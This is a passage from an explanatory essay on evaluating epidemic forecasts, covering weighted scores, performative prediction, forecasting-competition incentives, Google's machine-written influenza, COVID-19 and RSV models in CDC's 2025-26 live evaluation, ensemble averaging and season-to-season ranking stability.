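Threshold weighting makes a search's score emphasise chosen outcomes, such as surges, but it doesn't add evidence about them. In their first simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on unweighted scores. On six quiet weeks, a weighted score would favour the program that gave surges the lowest probability, even though the weighting was meant to prevent this.

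The dilemma also affects how to read the results on turning points. Lopez and colleagues found that teams mostly predicted too few cases in rising phases and too many in falling ones, but they assigned each week to a phase after the fact, using its actual trend. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, even well-calibrated forecasts look too moderate when an evaluator picks out the extreme outcomes afterwards. Honest forecasters who could not know when a wave would turn would therefore produce some of this pattern. But most teams were overconfident even without selection by phase, since their 95% intervals contained far fewer than 95% of outcomes over the whole period.

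An evaluator can safely group weeks by information available on the forecast date. For instance, a team could test its program on all weeks that followed two successive rises, whether or not the rise continued.

### When people heed the warning

A forecast can also score badly because people acted on it and prevented some of the cases it predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose 200 people will need hospital care if nobody is warned, but a published forecast leads people to take precautions that prevent five admissions for every ten it predicts above 80.

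| Published forecast | Admissions that follow | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 120 |
| 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 320 | 80 | 240 |

The forecast of 200 correctly describes what would happen without a warning, and it prevents 60 admissions. The forecast of 160 has an error of zero but prevents only 40, so a forecast that matches the outcome it produces isn't necessarily the best one to publish. Economists showed in the 1950s that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

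Rewarding low admissions instead would be no better, because the forecast of 320 would then score best. People would soon stop believing forecasts like that. Forecasters could avoid this by stating their assumptions, for example by predicting 200 admissions if behaviour stays the same. But nobody can score such a forecast directly once behaviour has changed.

The size of this problem depends on the decision. Staffing more beds doesn't change how many people fall ill, and Gerding and colleagues limit their score to decisions of this kind. Feedback over the hubs' horizons of up to three weeks is probably small in an ordinary influenza season and larger in a pandemic, when a forecast may influence restrictions on the whole population. Retrospective evaluation has an advantage here because a new program that would have predicted a past wave early gets full credit, since nobody saw the prediction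 and acted on it.

People also react to the epidemic itself, whether or not they see a forecast. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a paper on models that include such reactions, notes that relationships learned from earlier data can stop holding when a government announces restrictions, which is when accurate predictions matter most. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Adding behaviour to a program is not a simple fix because, according to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different epidemics. A search that ranks programs by past error would have little basis for choosing between those assumptions.

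### Competing for first place

The first section described a team with a reason to gamble on finishing first, even though the WIS is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%, though her expected score gets worse.

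The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball said he had modelled the other competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. An automated search could do the same for epidemics if a team set it to maximise the chance of coming first. Minimising average WIS creates no such incentive.

A long season should discourage teams from gambling on bold forecasts, because they lose points each time one fails. But one national wave drives most of a winter's results, so a team that predicts an unusually large wave will be right or wrong in most states at once.

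Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Such a rule has a limited number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some changes to her report make no difference. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is 50% plus half of the difference found by taking her score minus the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is one minus the Brier score, the forecaster in the example has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

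With a single event, this lottery chooses a winner almost at random, and few teams would accept that as a way to pick the best forecaster. A second version holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honest forecasts only if news about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another, which isn't true of admissions in neighbouring states.

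Hubs could instead stop treating first place as the main achievement. Dudley and Eisenberg propose publishing how much each model improves the ensemble and how closely its errors follow those of other models. This would give teams a reason to try new data and methods instead of refining familiar ones, but it could also encourage them to exaggerate. If the ensemble were the average of two forecasts, and the other team predicted 100 admissions, a team that expected 140 would improve the ensemble most by submitting 180, which would bring the average to 140. CDC takes the median of many forecasts, which limits this problem because a single team can't move the median very far.

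## Did machine-written models hold up in real time?

Many of the problems described so far arise from testing models on weeks whose outcomes were already known. In the winter of 2025-26, Martinson and colleagues tested Google's system in real time. They used tree search to write models that forecast influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. An ensemble of these models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC hubs' ensembles.

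The live results are the strongest evidence against the worry that an automated search finds models that only look good on past data. Live forecasts can't draw on stored answers, corrected counts or anything about the wave in the language model's training data, and there is no reason to expect a program that did well by luck in its validation window to keep doing well.

### Three diseases at once

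Matching a hub ensemble is hard. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the influenza ensemble scored better than 27 of the 28 individual models, so a new model that only equalled the ensemble would have beaten nearly all of them that year.

Testing three diseases also adds more evidence than testing one disease in more states would. A model that happens to suit the timing of the national influenza wave will score well in most states, but this luck won't help much with RSV. The three tests are not fully independent, since Christmas disrupts reporting for all three diseases and the same system wrote all the models, but luck alone is still unlikely to produce good results in all three.

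RSV was a "cold start", meaning the system had very little past data to learn from. US hospitals have had to report RSV admissions nationally only since November 2024, so compulsory reports covered about one complete winter. With so little data, a good program is hard to distinguish from a lucky one. Martinson and colleagues nevertheless report that the system coped. A likely explanation is that RSV returns every winter and has a large scientific literature, so the language model could propose sensible programs before any were scored. If so, the RSV result is better evidence of the language model's prior knowledge than of the search's effectiveness.

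These results aren't directly comparable with the 10% lead in ERA's retrospective study of 2024-25, because the newer work used distances on a log scale, an automated judge and an ensemble of different models. Bracher and Funk had also found that ERA's lead disappeared in places where the hospital counts hardly changed after the forecast. The live results are good evidence for the newer system but don't confirm the earlier 10% figure.

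A better comparison would run the same models on both incomplete and complete data. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes two models that researchers ran every week from May to October 2025 for the same three diseases. The researchers later compared the weekly results with an analysis of the season's complete data and concluded that the models had performed reasonably well in real time. Google could do the same with its submitted programs to measure how much accuracy they lose when counts are incomplete.

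### Google's place in CDC's ranking

CDC published its own evaluation of the season's influenza forecasts on 30 September 2026. Shamsi (2026) announced the same day, in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, that Google had come first. It matters that CDC did the scoring because Shamsi is one of the researchers behind the live study.

CDC received forecasts from 53 models by 34 teams and evaluated the 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts. Its own ensemble ranked seventh. Twelve models, including the ensemble, beat a baseline that repeats the previous week's count in every jurisdiction. More than two thirds of the models did worse than the baseline in at least one jurisdiction.

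Google's forecasts were also part of the hub ensemble they were competing against, so the ensemble wasn't purely human-written. *Recent scores* (2026), a page by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group, shows two influenza entries from Google in February 2026, FluBoostQR and FluEns. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists FluEns among the models that contributed to that week's forecast. This overlap doesn't make the comparison unfair, because one model can't move the median of dozens very far, and any improvement Google brought to the ensemble made it harder to beat.

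The ensemble did worst when admissions changed quickly. Admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. CDC found that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increase in late December and the fall in mid-January. Similarly, two years earlier, the models' intervals contained the fewest outcomes at the peak, on 30 December 2023.

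Google's first place doesn't show that its forecasts were better in those weeks. About two thirds of the weekly rounds came after mid-January, so a model could build a lead during the long decline. The evaluation also begins with forecasts from 22 November, after the rise had started, so it can't show which models could have been used to warn hospitals before the rise.

A live test doesn't change what the score measures. In 2023-24, CDC calculated the WIS on the logarithms of the counts, and Google used log-scale distances in its search. If CDC kept this method in 2025-26, Google won on much the same measure that it had optimised. That is fair, but a forecast that neglects something hospitals need could win in the same way.

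The way CDC averaged scores in 2023-24 could have affected the ranking. CDC describes comparing each model's geometric mean WIS with the baseline's. Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the scores. If CDC did this forecast by forecast, its method has the flaw described earlier and unduly favours narrow intervals like Forecaster B's. Earlier hub evaluations took ordinary averages first and used the geometric mean only to combine comparisons between pairs of models. CDC probably did the same, but its description is ambiguous.

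### Why average several winners?

If a team relies on a single winning program, its forecasts also depend on quirks that happened to suit the validation window. Averaging the predictions of several programs can cancel some of the resulting error. Suppose one program overreacts to rises and predicts 130 admissions, while another pulls its predictions towards zero and predicts 90. If 104 people are admitted, the errors are 26 and 14, but the average prediction of 110 is off by only 6.

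If the second program had predicted 120 instead, the errors would have been 26 and 16, and the average prediction of 125 would have been wrong by 21, halfway between them. Averaging helped in the first case because the outcome lay between the two predictions.

The same is true of the WIS. If an ensemble averages its members' quantiles, its WIS can never be higher than the average of their scores, and it is lower when their errors point in different directions. It can still be higher than the score of the best member, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be. (CDC's ensemble takes a median, which doesn't have this guarantee but is less sensitive to a single absurd forecast.)

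A team loses little individual accuracy by using several programs instead of one. In the earlier example with 2,000 programs, where a fifth of each program's apparent lead was real, the best-scoring program had an expected true WIS of 27.5, while the ten best-scoring programs had an average expected true WIS of about 27.7. Averaging their forecasts would usually improve WIS by more than this 0.2-point difference, unless the programs were nearly identical.

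How much it gains depends on how similar the errors are. If each of *k* models has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

The table gives this for models with a typical error of 10 admissions.

| Models in the ensemble | Correlation 0.36 | Correlation 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
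| 2 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 9.0 |

The error can't fall below 6 in the first column or 9 in the second, however many models the team adds. Dudley and Eisenberg's argument for valuing independence applies strongly here, because machine-written models could err together for several reasons. The same language model may write them all, they learn from the same admissions data, and the search may choose them on the same weeks. If a quiet autumn favours narrow intervals, it does so in every search. Averaging the models wouldn't widen those intervals, since ten intervals that run from 95 to 105 average to the same interval.

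Martinson and colleagues describe their models as methodologically diverse, which should have helped, but diversity is hard to judge from code. Aygün and colleagues measured how similar ERA's COVID-19 programs were by converting them into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. This can reveal near copies, but two programs with very different code may both miss a surge because nothing in past admissions pointed to it. A better check would be to correlate the programs' errors in live forecasts, especially in weeks when the trend changed.

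Human-written models also share errors, and averaging can't correct an error that most of the models make. Many of the German models for 2024-25 predicted a decline too early. Schienle reports that their ensemble was among the best performers but, unlike in earlier projects, didn't consistently beat the individual models.

### Does last year's winner win again?

A health agency choosing a model for this winter needs to know whether last winter's ranking will still hold. In *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons*, Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023) ranked FluSight entries by median WIS relative to the baseline in 2021-22 and 2022-23. Eleven of the contributed entries had regular submissions in both seasons.

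Several entries and the hub's ensemble ranked high in both seasons, but the ranks of other entries changed a lot. One did much better in the second season, and another did much worse. The two seasons were very different, so a model that suited one would not necessarily suit the other. In 2021-22, influenza peaked unusually late, and some states had their highest admission rates in May. The next season mostly followed the usual winter pattern, though some southern states had high rates as early as October.

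A different model also came first in each season from 2023-24 to 2025-26. The University of Massachusetts model flusion won in 2023-24. Delphi's *season summary 2025* ranks PSI-PROF first for 2024-25, with an average WIS of 128.6 against 140.8 for the hub's ensemble. When Delphi scored only a single predicted number from each forecast, a model from Indiana University had the lowest average error. Google came first in 2025-26. Some of the change could come from the measure, since Delphi scored raw counts and the rankings don't all use the same scale.

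*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest record, ten seasons between 2014-15 and 2024-25. Performance varied from season to season, and no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models at forecasting doctor visits, but this advantage didn't persist in the more recent seasons, when the target was hospital admissions. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every season.

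Teams that had taken part for longer tended to forecast better, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. If experience made no difference, a test at the 5% level would find an association in about one season in 20 on average. Teams may learn from their mistakes, or the weaker ones may drop out. Either way, a team's history gives some indication of its future accuracy, though it doesn't identify the next winner.

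A good model can lose first place without getting worse. Suppose half of the variation in 39 models' season scores reflects lasting skill and the rest depends on how well each model suits that winter. If both parts are normally distributed, the winner scores on average about 2.15 standard deviations better than the typical model. Its expected lead the next season is half as large, which would usually put it in about sixth place. If only a fifth of the variation reflects lasting skill, the winner would usually drop to about 14th.

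This is selection bias again, even though the teams made every forecast in advance, so the top model's score in 2025-26 probably overstates its skill. Martinson and colleagues' comparison with the hub ensembles is less prone to this bias if they chose which ensemble to compare before the season, because they then couldn't have picked a winner based on the results. "Matched or outperformed" is therefore a less exciting result than first place, but more reliable.

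### How much can one winter settle?

If all 39 influenza models had been equally good, each would have had a 1 in 39 chance of coming first. Google had two entries, so if CDC ranked both, the chance that one of them came first would have been about 1 in 20. Together with the results for COVID-19 and RSV, this makes it very unlikely that the search had merely fitted noise rather than found patterns that carried over to a new winter.

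The machine-written models may still have overfitted. Suppose a model's WIS is 60% of the baseline's in validation and 70% in the live season, while its closest rival finishes at 75%. The model wins, even though its improvement over the baseline has shrunk from 40% to 30%. Its rivals' improvement has probably shrunk too, since people also tune their models on past seasons. Measuring the overfitting would require the submitted models' validation scores and an adjustment for how difficult the new season was.

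CDC classed the influenza season as moderate, but Google's models still faced a steep wave and some unexpected disease patterns. Slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) show that the highest weekly hospitalisation rate was about level with the record in the surveillance network they used. The cumulative rate was the third highest on record, and for children aged 5 to 17 it was the highest. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak was within the range CDC had expected, but that the individual diseases behaved differently from what experts had predicted.

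Machine-written models have been tested in real time under few other conditions. CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season* classed that season as high severity, but Google's test on it was retrospective. A single season also provides little evidence about rare failures. If seasons are independent, a model that fails badly in one season out of five has an 80% chance of avoiding a bad failure in its first season and a 51% chance of avoiding one in its first three. That chance falls below 5% only after 14 seasons.

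The present season is already different. ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported in October that the influenza hospitalisation rate was the highest for the time of year since the 2010 season, though still fairly low. Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that 11.3% of influenza tests were positive by mid-November, compared with less than 2% in the same week of 2025. A model that relies heavily on the usual timing of the season could forecast these weeks badly. ERA's best hybrid from April 2025 relied partly on averages for the time of year, and its test on three spring weeks couldn't have revealed this weakness.

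A new pathogen would be a much harder test. The RSV result is the closest available evidence, but only the admissions data were new. Doctors already knew when RSV usually arrives and whom it makes most ill, and the language model had probably been trained on much of their work. In the first months of a pandemic, there would be no earlier season to validate on and little literature to draw on. Testing rules and people's behaviour could also change from week to week. Automated search might still be useful because it can rewrite models faster than people can, but the 2025-26 season didn't test this.

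### When a live test becomes selection data

A live season becomes a validation window, like a reused holdout, if its results are used to choose a model. This would happen if Google kept whichever of its two influenza entries did better, or if a state health department adopted the model at the top of CDC's ranking. The choice would be made in hindsight even though the forecasts were prospective.

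Delphi plots each influenza model's average score over the previous eight weeks, so a team can also see how its model is doing and change it during the season. Delphi changed its own entry several times in 2024-25. This is sensible forecasting practice, and each new forecast is still made before the outcome. But the season's score then reflects the team's decisions as well as its code, and it covers more than one version of the program.

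Rerunning the search would not repeat the real-time test, because a language model released next year may have been trained on text about the 2025-26 wave and which methods did well in it. The teams' original submissions will still be valid evidence about the models that produced them. If a model has been chosen or rewritten since then, its real-time record starts with its first forecast after the change.
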